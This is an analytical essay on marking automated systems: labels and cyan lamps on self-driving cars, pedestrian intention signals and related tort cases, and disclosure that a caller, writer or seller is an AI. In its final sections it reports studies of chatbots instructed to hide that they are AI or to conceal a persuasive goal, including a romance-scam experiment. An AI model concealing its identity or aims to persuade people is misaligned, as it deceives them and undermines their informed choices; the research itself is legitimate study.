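In 2016, Volvo planned to lease 100 self-driving cars to customers in London and decided not to mark them. Erik Coelingh, a senior engineer at the company, expected people to challenge marked cars by braking hard in front of them or getting in their way. "Just to be on the safe side they will all be unmarked cars," he said, according to IBTimes UK's *Autonomous Volvos will look like normal cars to prevent bullying*. A driver in a survey by the London School of Economics also expected to take advantage of self-driving cars: "I'll be overtaking all the time because they'll be sticking to the rules."

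The reasoning behind Volvo's decision is plausible:

1. A self-driving car will nearly always give way to avoid a crash.
2. People who know this can push in front of it at little risk to themselves.
3. A label tells them which cars they can do this to.

Therefore, labelled cars will have to put up with more aggressive driving than unmarked ones.

Bullying is a safety problem as well as a nuisance. If somebody cuts in and a taxi brakes hard, its passenger may be hurt and the car behind may hit it. The driver of that car is also a third party, and had no part in the bullying.

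Coelingh admitted that he didn't know how other drivers would react, and said it would be interesting to compare marked and unmarked cars. The Maryland study made that comparison and found no clear increase in cut-ins or tailgating. But most of those drivers had never met a self-driving car, so they had had no chance to learn that it would give way. The Dutch drivers seem to have assumed that it would, and those who followed the "self-driving" car before overtaking it became bolder with practice, pulling back in closer to it on later runs.

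This suggests that staring may decrease over time as people get used to driverless cars, while bullying may increase as they find out what they can get away with. Short studies of people who are new to the technology would therefore overestimate the staring and underestimate the bullying.

People may also feel less guilty about mistreating a machine. Liu, Zhai and Li (2022), in *Is it OK to bully automated cars?*, showed 956 people a video in which a car repeatedly brakes in front of another. They told some that the car behind was automated and others that a person was driving it. When the questions mentioned the automated car or human driver behind, people rated the front car's behaviour as more acceptable, less risky and less immoral if the victim was automated. When the questions mentioned only the front car's behaviour, the two groups' answers did not differ.

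Liu and colleagues conclude that automated cars might need to hide what they are. Their result supports the idea that drawing attention to the machine weakens moral restraint. But the participants were judging someone else's driving from a video. Many people who would excuse a stranger for braking in front of an automated car would not do it themselves, if only because they might get hit. The study also used the wording of its question to draw attention to the victim, and a label on a car door may do so less strongly.

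Large and colleagues cite earlier field studies in which some pedestrians behaved aggressively towards an apparently driverless car, and others played with it to test its sensors. These studies don't show that a label causes such behaviour, because an empty driver's seat is enough to provoke it.

Companies still make Volvo's argument. In April 2026, the international carmakers' association OICA told the UN that lamps identifying automated vehicles had no demonstrated net safety benefit in the real world. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of its paper, OICA also warned of public violence, cargo robbery and risks to children travelling in the cars. Carmakers are right that nobody has demonstrated a net benefit, but they have an interest in avoiding a new requirement, and nobody has shown that the lamps increase violence.

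It is hard to tell from attacks on driverless taxis in 2025 and 2026 whether labels make self-driving vehicles a target. People can recognise a taxi with spinning sensors on its roof and nobody at the wheel without any label, so there is no fleet of unrecognisable taxis to compare it with, and removing the label would do little to protect it. The case for leaving labels off is better for private cars and lorries with discreet sensors, which can pass for ordinary vehicles.

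Even for these vehicles, hiding may not work for long, because people can recognise a car that always keeps to the speed limit and always yields. Concealment also withholds the information from everybody to thwart a few bullies, when most people say they want to know. It would be fairer to act against the bullies, whose number plates the car's cameras can often record.

### Turquoise lamps

A painted label also works less well on a car that drives itself only some of the time, because the words stay on the door when a person takes over. Engineers have therefore proposed marker lamps that light up only while the automated system is driving. SAE International, which writes technical standards for vehicles, first issued voluntary guidelines for these lamps in 2019 and revised them in *Automated Driving System (ADS) Marker Lamp* (2025). The lamps are usually turquoise, which American officials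 call cyan.

Mercedes already uses turquoise lamps on cars that can drive themselves in some conditions, according to a post by Stanford CIS, a law school research centre. The post also shows lights of a similar colour on cars that cannot drive themselves. If drivers can fit turquoise lights for decoration, people will soon learn very little from the colour, so a useful rule about lamps would have to prevent decorative use.

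As of early December 2026, neither American federal rules nor UN rules require cyan lamps to signal self-driving mode. On October 23, NHTSA proposed to allow them. Potter, in *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode*, reports that the lamps would be optional for manufacturers and that a driverless car without them would remain legal. They would come on only when nobody in the car is expected to watch the road. A car with the lamps would need four to eight steady lights at least 15 inches above the ground, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Draft Would Allow Cyan Lamps* (2026). Public comments closed on November 25, and NHTSA has not yet decided on a final rule.

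In October 2026, the UN's vehicle-lighting group discussed a first draft of an international regulation. Japan wanted to finish it without delay, but the European Commission and the Netherlands had reservations about turquoise. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the chair asked for a formal document for the next session. Under the drafting task force's proposals, the lamps would switch on automatically in countries that require them and stay off in countries that prohibit them.

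A September proposal to the task force, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS marker lamps* (2026), lists the lamps' aims as social acceptance, easier traffic enforcement and smooth passage for emergency vehicles. Supporters mostly don't claim that the lamps will prevent collisions with pedestrians. The stated aims are sensible. A police officer who sees someone at the wheel watching a film needs to know whether the car is driving itself, and a firefighter who wants a car to move needs to know whether to signal to the person inside.

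However, the lamps could help pedestrians when someone is sitting at the wheel of a private car that is driving itself, a situation the studies have hardly examined. If the woman at the wheel looks up from her phone and smiles as the car approaches a crossing, a pedestrian may think that she has seen him and will stop. A turquoise lamp could show him that she is not driving. It would be much less useful on a taxi with an empty driver's seat, because there is no one whose behaviour he could misread.

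Even then, he learns only that he can't rely on her, not whether the car has detected him or will stop. A regulator can therefore support the lamps because they help the police, and still refuse to let companies use them as a defence against pedestrians' claims.

NHTSA's optional rule could at least produce better evidence, because only some cars would have the lamps. Comparing companies would be misleading, since those that fit the lamps may also have better software or drive on quieter streets. A company could avoid this problem by fitting lamps to a random half of its fleet and publishing the number of collisions, hard braking events and attacks for each half.

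## Signals that say what a vehicle will do next

Unlike a "self-driving" label, an intention signal changes with what the vehicle is about to do. If a light means "I am stopping", a pedestrian can use it to decide whether to step out now. This can help her much more than a label can, but any time the signal is wrong, it can lead her in front of a moving car.

Pedestrians judge a car mainly by how it moves, so a light is useful only if it gives them information they can't yet get from the car's braking.

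### Lights, words and lamps

The most common design is a light band, a strip of LEDs around the windscreen or along the bumper. A steady glow usually means that the automated system is driving, and slow pulsing means that the car is giving way. People don't have to read anything, but they have to learn what the pulsing means. Other cars display text, such as "Stopping". A third design, the signal lamp, points a beam at a pedestrian the car has detected, to replace the eye contact she might have had with a driver.

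These displays also differ in whether the company can answer for the message. It can answer for "I have seen you" and "I am stopping" because both are about the car itself. "Cross" tells the pedestrian what to do and suggests that nothing else is coming, but the company doesn't control other traffic.

In *User Gesticulation Inside an Automated Vehicle with External Communication can Cause Confusion*, Colley, Wankmüller and colleagues compared two of these messages. They showed 59 people online videos of an approaching car that displayed "Stopping", "Cross" or nothing. The person inside sat still, waved or gestured for the pedestrian to stop. Viewers felt much less confident about crossing when the display read "Cross" but someone in the driver's seat gestured for them to stop, even though the researchers had explained that the car drove itself. "Stopping" caused less confusion and made people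 more willing to cross.

Avoiding liability is another reason to describe the car instead of instructing the pedestrian. In *Pre-instruction for Pedestrians Interacting Autonomous Vehicles with eHMI*, Liu and Hirayama (2023) report an experiment in a Japanese car park, where the car displayed a message meaning "not moving" once it had stopped. They chose this message partly to avoid liability for accidents, and wrote that pedestrians "are responsible for their decisions and behaviors". They also wanted a vague message so that they could test whether explaining it helped, and they found that it did. Without an explanation, they noted, a pedestrian might think that the car had broken down and needed help.

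A better reason to prefer descriptions is that people find them clearer, according to Colley's results. But a company that chose a message because it was vague, and then blamed pedestrians for misreading it, would be shifting its own responsibility onto them.

### How much does a light add to braking?

*From Visions to Reality* (Lau, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested a light band with 43 people on a closed track in Germany. A van with a hidden driver approached at 30 km/h and stopped 7.5 metres away. On some runs it braked gently from 27.5 metres, and on others harder from 20 metres. The band stayed dark, glowed steadily, or began to pulse when the van was 27.5 metres away. The researchers explained the lights beforehand and asked people to cross as soon as they recognised that the van was giving way.

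On average, people started to cross 1.52 seconds after the van began braking when the band pulsed, 2.50 seconds when the band was dark, and 2.66 seconds when it glowed steadily. The steady light, which showed only that the van was driving itself, did not help them to cross sooner. They rated the van's behaviour as less safe with the steady light than with no light, perhaps because they were waiting for the light to pulse.

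People seemed to react faster to the late braking, but this is mostly because the clock started later. At 30 km/h, the van took 0.9 seconds to travel between the two braking points. Adding this to the late-braking times gives a fairer comparison:

| Average time before people set off | Early braking, from when it began | Late braking, from when it began | Late braking, from when the van was 27.5 metres away |
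|---|---|---|---|
| No light | 3.06 seconds | 1.94 seconds | About 2.8 seconds |
| Pulsing light | 1.96 seconds | 1.08 seconds | About 2.0 seconds |

The pulsing light therefore saved people about a second, whichever way the van braked. But when the van braked late, seven people started crossing before it began to slow. Without braking, it would have reached them in 3.3 seconds at most, and the street was over five metres wide. If the light had been wrong and the van had kept going, they would probably still have been in the road when it arrived.

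*Go Ahead, Please!* (Loew et al., 2022) compared three displays on a private road at a university in Munich. The 30 participants, mostly students, thought they were helping to test GPS tracking. A car with a hidden driver approached at 20 km/h, and its display came on as it began to brake, seven metres away. The times below are measured from that moment.

| Display | Intended message | Average time before people set off |
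|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2.3 seconds |
| Whole light band pulses | "I'm letting you go ahead" | 1.41 seconds |
| Part of the band lights up and follows the pedestrian | "I saw you" | 1.71 seconds |
| Pulsing band and signal lamp | Both messages | 1.54 seconds |

Only the two displays with a pulsing band were significantly better than no display. Only 13 people noticed the signal lamp, and three mistook it for a camera. When a signal means "I saw you", a pedestrian still has to work out whether the car will stop, which may be why the band that followed the pedestrian did less to speed up crossing.

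The car stopped on every run, so some participants may have learned that they could always cross. The researchers also had to discard the results from one of their two crossing points. When they asked participants how they knew what the car would do, 16 mentioned its braking and 11 mentioned a display.

A person was driving in both experiments, but the car in *Pedestrian and Passenger Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles* (Izquierdo, Alonso and colleagues, 2024) drove itself, with a backup driver ready to take over. 32 people encountered the car at a zebra crossing on a Spanish campus, with and without a light strip on its bumper. The strip was red while the car cruised at 30 km/h and turned green when it began to brake. The car stopped either gently, over 40 metres, or more firmly, over 20 metres.

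When the car braked gently, the green light led people to step into its lane sooner, while it was further away and moving faster. When it braked firmly, people said the light made them more confident, but they did not step out significantly sooner. Izquierdo and colleagues conclude that the car's movement mattered more to people than the light.

Braking strength alone does not explain why the light didn't help when the car braked "aggressively" in the Spanish experiment. That braking, at 1.73 metres per second squared, was exactly as strong as the gentle braking in the German experiment, where the light saved about a second. The instructions may explain the difference. Lau's participants knew that a pulsing light meant the van was giving way, whereas Izquierdo's had been told only that green meant the car had detected something and was "acting accordingly", which is a much weaker assurance.

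Once the car is braking, a signal that people understand lets them cross about a second earlier at best, and sometimes makes no measurable difference. That second could help traffic flow, and people also report feeling safer. But the experiments don't show that the lights prevent collisions, because every car that signalled it was stopping did stop. Crossing earlier is better only if the signal is correct.

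### Hundreds of studies and few lights on the road

Tran, Dey and Tomitsch (2026) reviewed 620 publications in *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles*. They considered pooling the results in a meta-analysis, which might have given a firmer answer, but decided that the studies were too different to combine. Researchers had measured different things under the same name, and some had left out the size of the effects they found. Tran and colleagues found growing agreement that displays should be simple and make the car's intention clear, but continuing disagreement about whether cars need them at all.

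They also cite an earlier review, which found that virtual-reality studies tend to give clear, positive results, while tests with real vehicles are more mixed. This is a reason to be careful with results such as those of *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems* (2025), which reports that pedestrians crossed earlier and more confidently, and asked for text, labels and even speedometers on the outside of cars.

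More information can also distract pedestrians. *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition* (2025) compared a display that came on at a fixed distance with one that responded to what the pedestrian seemed about to do. In one scenario, the fixed-distance display helped people understand the car but distracted them from the rest of the traffic, while the responsive display came on in only 17 of 32 trials. A street full of taxis all pulsing at once could be much more distracting than the single car used in most experiments.

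Companies have put few of these designs on the road. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, has tried a display on its cars' roof domes. Tran and colleagues found that most publicly documented self-driving vehicles in China seem to have no dedicated display for people outside. Pedestrians there have to rely on how the vehicles move.

### When the light is wrong

*External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues, 2020) tested what people do when a reliable signal fails. Sixty people crossed a virtual street in a simulator that let them walk freely. The researchers told them that a pulsing light band meant the car was yielding, and that a car without the light might or might not yield. In the first 36 trials, every car with the light on yielded. On the 37th, the light came on when the car was 38 metres away, but the car kept going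 at 48 km/h, which gave people less than three seconds to react.

The researchers left out seven participants who had repeatedly walked in front of cars that weren't yielding. Of the other 53, 19 were on the road when the car passed, and it hit some of them. Most had walked up to the kerb and stopped, then set off when the light came on. Hardly any of the 53 had been on the road in the earlier trials with cars that did not yield, so the light had led many of them into danger they would otherwise have avoided.

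These people had reason to trust the light, since the researchers had told them what it meant and it had been right 18 times in a row. They might have been more cautious on a real street, where a mistake can kill. But people might become less cautious after seeing the light work thousands of times.

After 12 more normal trials, the light failed again, and only five people were on the road. Most seem to have learned to check that the car was slowing down. People can learn this by being hit in a simulator, but a safety measure for real streets can't depend on people learning that way.

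Later research suggests that age affects how people respond to false signals. In *Crossing in the dark*, Lee, Madigan and colleagues tested 29 people aged 18 to 35 and 17 aged 64 to 77 in a similar simulator. The light helped both groups cross sooner, but a false signal mainly affected the younger group. Older people waited longer for a car to slow down, which may have protected them. By contrast, Lee and colleagues report that in an earlier video study, Hensch and colleagues' *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians' Trust*, older people's acceptance of the signals fell less than younger people's after a malfunction. Surveys of how much people like a signal may therefore be a poor way to predict who will rely on it when crossing.

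The timing of a light may matter especially to children. *Deciding when to cross in front of an autonomous vehicle* (2024) suggests that an early light may lead children to set off well before the car has stopped, while a late one may make them wait. Without a light, children relied too much on gradual slowing as a sign that the car would yield.

For adults, the evidence on timing is less clear. Kaleefathullah and colleagues accustomed some people to a light that came on a second before braking and others to one that came on a second after. About the same proportion of each group was on the road at the first failure, but all five people on the road at the second were from the late-light group. The researchers suggest that the early-light group had time to check the car's movement and had learned to do so.

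Even so, a light that can come on only once the car is braking seems safer than one that announces a plan, because the plan may change and the announcement could prompt someone to step out before the car has begun to slow. Waiting until the car brakes does lose part of the second that the light would have saved.

A light can also mislead people when it is working properly. A taxi may signal that it is stopping for someone at the next crossing, and a pedestrian nearer to it may think the signal is for her. Kaleefathullah and colleagues recommend teaching the public about this. That would help some people, but a company can't expect every child and tourist to have been taught, and it should not treat those who haven't been as careless.

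If a light that means "I am *not* stopping" goes dark by mistake, people who have learned to rely on it may think they can cross, whereas the same fault in a "stopping" light only makes them wait a little longer than they need to. Colley and colleagues left "not stopping" messages out of their experiment because nobody was planning to use them and researchers had not explored them. Such a signal could warn a pedestrian about a particular taxi, but it would have to be extremely reliable.

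### Drivers who wave others on

Human drivers have always signaled their intentions by hand, and American courts have had to decide who pays when a wave leads to an accident. In a typical case, a driver stops and waves someone through, and a vehicle in another lane hits that person. The driver had no duty to wave, but under the second *Restatement of Torts*, a person who carelessly gives false information can be liable if the recipient reasonably acts on it and is physically hurt. The difficulty is deciding whether a wave means "the road is clear" or only "I will let you go first".

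Some courts leave this to the jury. In *Sweet v. Ringwelski* (1961), a truck driver waved a ten-year-old girl across the road, and a car hit her. The Michigan Supreme Court held that a jury should decide whether the truck driver was negligent. In *Key v. Hamilton* (2012), an Indiana appeal court upheld a verdict against a driver who had waved another motorist into the path of a motorcyclist.

Other courts hold that the person who waves promises very little. In *Peka v. Boose* (1988), a Michigan appeals court treated a wave to another motorist as only giving up the right to go first. In *Gilmer v. Ellington* (2008), a California appeals court held that a driver who let a turning car through owed no duty to the motorcyclist who collided with it.

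The outcome depends partly on whom the driver is waving to. An adult at the wheel has her own duty to check for traffic, and can usually edge forward until she can see it. A child on foot is more likely to take a wave from an adult as a promise that it is safe to cross, and may not be able to see past a truck.

A taxi that signals "I am stopping", and does stop, is in much the same position as the driver in *Peka*. If another car then hits the pedestrian, the company can say that its signal was true and concerned only its own taxi. The company would find this harder to argue if the display had read "Cross" or shown a green walking figure. The taxi's sensors may also have detected the other car, which would make the signal look more careless than a wave from a driver who hadn't seen that car.

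If the taxi signals that it is stopping and then hits her itself, *Peka* and *Gilmer* are little help to the company, because the signal was about the taxi's own movement and was false. A company whose taxi carelessly runs into someone is usually liable anyway, so the signal may mainly affect how a jury divides the fault. The company could argue that she stepped out too soon, but she could reply that she relied on the light.

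People can come to rely on the absence of a signal too. In *Erie Railroad v. Stewart* (1930), a railway had chosen to post a watchman at a level crossing, and he failed to warn a truck of an approaching train. A federal appeal court held that travellers who knew about the watchman could rely on him, even if no law required the railway to employ one. A company that taught people in a city to expect a "not stopping" light could face a similar claim if the light failed.

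A company that labels its taxis "self-driving" may hope to argue in court that a pedestrian knew what she was dealing with. If it fits them with intention signals, she can argue that she relied on the signal. The law therefore gives companies some reason to prefer labels, even though signals that work are more useful to pedestrians. Allowing a bare label to reduce liability would strengthen that incentive.

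Careful wording will not remove the risk. Liu and Hirayama's "not moving" message is not an instruction to cross, so it might protect a company when another car causes the accident. But if the taxi starts moving while the message is still on, the message is false, and the pedestrian had good reason to believe it.

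## Being told that a caller, writer or seller is an AI

A restaurant employee who hears "I'm an AI" can ask questions, offer a worse price or hang up. Experiments on disclosure seem to contradict each other. In one, telling customers that a caller was a bot cut sales by about four-fifths. In another, telling readers that an AI had written an argument did not change how persuasive they found it.

The results make more sense if we ask separately whether people notice they are dealing with an AI, whether they trust it less, whether they act differently and whether they end up better off. A customer may trust a bot less and still buy from it. If she hangs up instead, she may have missed a bargain or avoided a bad deal.

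### Can people tell without being told?

Telling people that they are dealing with an AI informs them only if they didn't already know, and in writing they often can't tell. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had people chat for five minutes with a person and an AI at the same time and then pick out the person. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had instructions to play a humanlike character, they picked it as the person 73% of the time.

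Turing tests that allow more than five minutes have had mixed results. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot, 2025) set no time limit, and only one participant mistook the older GPT-4 for a person. Extra time did not help much against a newer model in Finland. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026), 36 people questioned a human and ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish, in games that lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Seventeen identified the human, 16 chose the AI and three were too unsure to count. Many took slang as a sign of a human writer, and judgements based on language were wrong more often than right.

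Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Beyond pass or fail*, showing more than 3,800 people pairs of short answers to questions about a story, one written by a person and one by an AI. On a scale where zero means guessing, people scored 1.36 at spotting GPT-4's answers but 0.77 at spotting GPT-5's. GPT-5 scored about 2 when it judged the same kind of pairs, so the text still contained clues that people missed. People did better in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), where their accuracy ranged from 64% to 74% depending on the model.

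AI voices have been easier to recognise in conversation. In *Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 397 people listened to recordings of short conversations. They took each of nine voice systems from 2025 for a person between 7% and 31% of the time, compared with 87% for real people speaking English. What the systems said made sense, but their rhythm and emphasis sounded wrong.

A synthetic voice reading a script may be harder to recognize. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, played 22 people the openings of 16 scam calls, half read by humans and half by commercial software. The researchers had written each "um" into the script. Listeners were right only 37.5% of the time, and most of them took six of the eight AI voices for human. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, but the result gives little reason to rely on people to recognize an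 AI voice by ear.

Unlike the receptionist who took the Duplex call, all these people knew they might be dealing with an AI. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, participants exchanged messages with a human and an AI instructed never to reveal what it was. They trusted the AI more than the human, and 46% complied with its request. A few had doubts, but nearly all of them decided their partner was human after all. When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of 22 participants could say which. They had seen the clues but had no reason to connect them, so even a brief disclosure could have helped them.

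### Two experiments from 2019

The best-known evidence that disclosure changes behaviour comes from sales calls. Luo and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a call from a chatbot or a human worker. Chatbots that didn't disclose their identity sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Disclosing it before the conversation reduced the purchase rate by more than 79.7%.

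Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt, kept the call short and thought the bot was less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it was as competent as the undisclosed one. Hang-ups did not explain the drop. It was smaller among people who had used AI before and when the bot identified itself later in the call.

Late disclosure helps the seller but is much less useful to the customer, who has by then given the bot time and courtesy she might have wanted to withhold. Lost sales also don't show that customers lost out, since some of those who turned down an unrequested sales pitch were probably right to. In *Artificial intelligence can improve sales by four times* (2019), Luo suggests that bots benefit consumers because companies save on labour and can charge less. That may be true, but the experiment measured purchases, not whether customers were glad of them.

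In *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which losses are easier to measure. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both do fairly well if both cooperate and badly if both defect, but a player who defects while the other cooperates does best. Each of 698 people played at least 50 rounds with the same partner, either a person or a bot. About half were told truthfully which it was, and the rest were told the opposite.

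People cooperated in 46% of rounds with bots and 41% with humans, regardless of whether they thought their partner was a bot or a human. The bot rewarded cooperation, forgave occasional lapses and punished persistent defection, while cooperation between two humans tended to decay. But people who thought their partner was a bot cooperated about ten percentage points less, which cancelled the bot's advantage. This gap appeared in the second round, even when the partner had just cooperated, and was still there after 50 rounds.

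The researchers also told 190 players that people do better if they treat the bot like a human, but this made essentially no difference. Players who cooperated more tended to earn more, so those who cooperated less with a disclosed bot probably reduced their own earnings as well as the bot's.

### Bargaining with someone labelled AI

A newer experiment shows that disclosure can also benefit the person who receives it while disadvantaging someone else. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had 2,234 people bargain in groups of three. In each round the group had 12 points to divide, and any two players could make a deal and leave out the third. Each player saw the others labelled "Human" or "AI" but didn't know their own label. All the players were people, so any difference between those labelled "Human" and those labelled "AI" came from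 how others responded to the label.

| In groups with both labels | Labelled AI | Labelled Human |
|---|---|---|
| Points in the first offer from a "Human" player who faced one opponent of each label | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| Rounds in which the player was part of the final deal | 83.5% | 88.2% |
| Average pay when part of the deal | £0.87 | £1.00 |
| Average pay per round, counting exclusion as zero | £0.73 | £0.88 |

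Players labelled AI earned about 18% less per round. Most of the gap came from worse terms rather than exclusion, and it showed little sign of shrinking over ten rounds. Players labelled human earned £0.88 a round in these mixed groups and £0.81 in groups where everyone was labelled human, so they seem to have gained at least part of what players labelled AI lost.

The gap was almost the same when the instructions said that the AI was acting on behalf of a human (£0.15 instead of £0.16), though Godazgar and colleagues could not quite rule out that this wording made a modest difference. Still, a customer whose agent asks a restaurant for a lower price for a party of twenty might get a worse offer if the agent says it is an AI, even if it adds that a person sent it.

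In the prisoner's dilemma, mistrust leaves less for both players, but when two sides are dividing a fixed sum, tougher bargaining by one side just moves money between them. So when disclosure reduces cooperation, the result may be an overall loss or a transfer from one side to the other, and counting only deals or sales doesn't show which.

### Labels that people believe and ignore

AI labels have much less effect on how persuasive political arguments are. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and didn't tell the rest who wrote it. Of those who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it. The messages raised support by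 an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, with no significant difference between the groups. The labels also didn't change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. However, older people reacted less favourably to the AI label than to the human one.

Earlier results were mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey, describes one experiment in which people found arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as written by an AI. In another, people thought the source of advice was less competent when they learned it was an AI, but they were just as willing to use the advice.

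*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports the best test of disclosure in conversations. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Some saw no disclosure, and some saw a prominent AI label before and throughout the chat. Others saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, which told it what to argue for, how to persuade and not to reveal its goal.

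| What people saw | Average shift towards the policy, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The label failed partly because people already knew what it disclosed. At least 98% in every group knew that they had been talking to an AI, and 29.5% of those who had seen no label remembered seeing one. Prior knowledge can't fully explain the failure, because the label in the American experiment also made no measurable difference, even though it was new information to most of the people who saw it and they believed it. Only 31% of people who saw no author in that experiment thought that an AI had written the message.

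Revealing the instructions told people what the chatbot was trying to do, so it was closer to an intention signal than a status disclosure. People then argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did not test revealing the purpose by itself, so part of the effect may have come from learning that the chatbot had orders to hide its goal. A company that had to reveal only its purpose might lose less influence.

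*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) studied hidden persuasion but did not test labels. All 3,160 participants knew they were using a chatbot. For eight weeks, some used one secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. This moved support for a specific proposal by about 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points. The subject never came up for 40% of people in the secret-persuasion group, which helps explain the small effect. The two groups had very different conversations, so the result doesn't show that announcing a persuasive purpose makes a chatbot more persuasive.

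### What people can do with the information

Whether a status disclosure changes behaviour seems to depend on what the recipient is deciding and what she can do in response. A customer on a sales call is deciding whether to give a stranger her time and money. She can easily hang up, and learning that the stranger is a machine removes the usual social reason to stay on the line. A player in the bargaining game can make a lower offer with one click. Both are deciding how to treat the other side, and the disclosure tells them who or what that is.

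Someone reading an argument for paying student athletes can judge it the same way whoever wrote it, and an AI label doesn't identify a claim she should check. If a chatbot wrote it, knowing the chatbot's instructions would at least give her a reason to ask what it left out.

The false tip to the Philadelphia police was worth something only if its writer had seen something, which an AI that fills in web forms can't have done. An AI label would probably have changed how a detective treated the tip far more than it changed readers' views on college sport. None of these experiments tested messages that rely on the writer's first-hand experience, so the persuasion results don't show that labels on witness statements, reviews or references are pointless.

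Sometimes the recipient can do nothing useful with a disclosure. A patient who learns that a hospital's only booking line uses an AI can trust the line less, but she still has to use it. Distrust alone is a poor measure of whether a disclosure works. *The transparency dilemma*, by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, reports that people who admit using AI for their work are trusted less. The research included 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Schilke and Reimann also found that people lose even more trust if somebody else exposes them, as the university reports elsewhere. Those results concern a person who used a tool, not an agent that makes a call. Lower trust is also harmful only if the work deserved more trust.

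### Repeated reminders

A regulator might require repeated disclosures if one does little, and some policies already require chatbots to keep reminding users that they are talking to a machine. The public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media scholar Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that these reminders may be ineffective or even harmful, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. People who seek out a chatbot for company already know it is not human, and those who are isolated may become more distressed each time it reminds them that they are not talking to a person.

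Their paper is an opinion piece, not an experiment, and they don't reject all reminders. Michigan State University (2026) reports that they want research on the best wording and on how reminders affect emotional dependence. The British chatbot experiment supports the first half of their argument, since a banner that stayed on the screen did not make people harder to persuade. People may also stop noticing a message they see every day. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that even their more effective disclosure could weaken with repetition.

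These worries mostly concern people who chose to use the chatbot. A receptionist who takes a two-minute call has no attachment to the AI that a reminder could disturb, and she needs to be told only once that the caller is an AI. Repeating the disclosure makes sense when the person on the other end may not know or remember it, for instance when she passes the call to her manager or when an agent resumes an email exchange after several weeks.

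### Does disclosure spoil useful cooperation?

The prisoner's dilemma results support a serious objection to disclosure. The hidden bots got more cooperation than humans did, and players who cooperated earned more. If people cooperate less with a known bot only because of a prejudice that its good behaviour doesn't remove, telling them it is a bot lowers their earnings. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues compare hiding the bot's identity to auditioning orchestra musicians behind a screen, which helps juries choose better players because they don't know who is playing.

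They think the people who deal with a company's bots, not the company, must decide whether the bots may hide that they are AI. An agent can't ask a receptionist for permission to pass as human without revealing that it is an AI, so people would have to agree to a general policy in advance.

The orchestra's jury has made such an agreement. It knows about the screen, can take it down, and can still hear the playing it has to judge. A receptionist who takes a call from an undisclosed AI agent doesn't know that anything is hidden. Most of the benefit may also go to the customer who sent the agent, in which case the receptionist is giving up information for that customer's convenience.

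A person may turn down an offer even when it would benefit her. People turn down good offers from pushy salesmen, and nobody thinks this entitles the salesman to disguise himself. If hiding the AI also wrongs her in itself, a small increase in cooperation is unlikely to make up for it. In Nature Middle East (2019), the data ethicist Brent Mittelstadt responded to the experiment by saying he preferred to "default to a right to know in most situations", or at least in those where the interaction could cause material or psychological harm.

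Some benefits of talking to an AI may depend on having chosen to. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports this for emotional support, and people who chose the AI thought it less judgemental than a human and better at keeping confidences. Disclosure can make an exchange easier for such people. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, cites early evidence that most people are at least as comfortable talking to an AI as to a person, particularly about sensitive subjects. A patient who would be embarrassed to describe her symptoms to a receptionist might be relieved to hear that the caller is an AI.

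The objection is stronger when a refusal harms someone other than the person refusing, like the woman who can't speak clearly on the phone and relies on an agent to reach her doctor. The bargaining experiment suggests that a receptionist might treat her worse even knowing that the agent speaks for a patient. This strengthens the case for requiring surgeries to accept such calls, because the receptionist's right to turn down a benefit to herself doesn't entitle her to turn one down for the patient.

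### From customers to strangers

Most of this evidence comes from customers or paid volunteers. Volunteers rarely quit. The British participants, for example, had to exchange at least two rounds of messages with the chatbot before they could continue. Outside an experiment, a campaign's AI label might have most of its effect by leading people not to reply, which a study can't measure if it keeps everybody in the chat.

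Many people hang up on unexpected calls. In *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), an AI interviewer reached 70 adults, of whom 29 hung up during the introduction and 30 finished the survey. The study had no comparison group with human callers, so it is unknown how many of the 29 hung up because of the AI.

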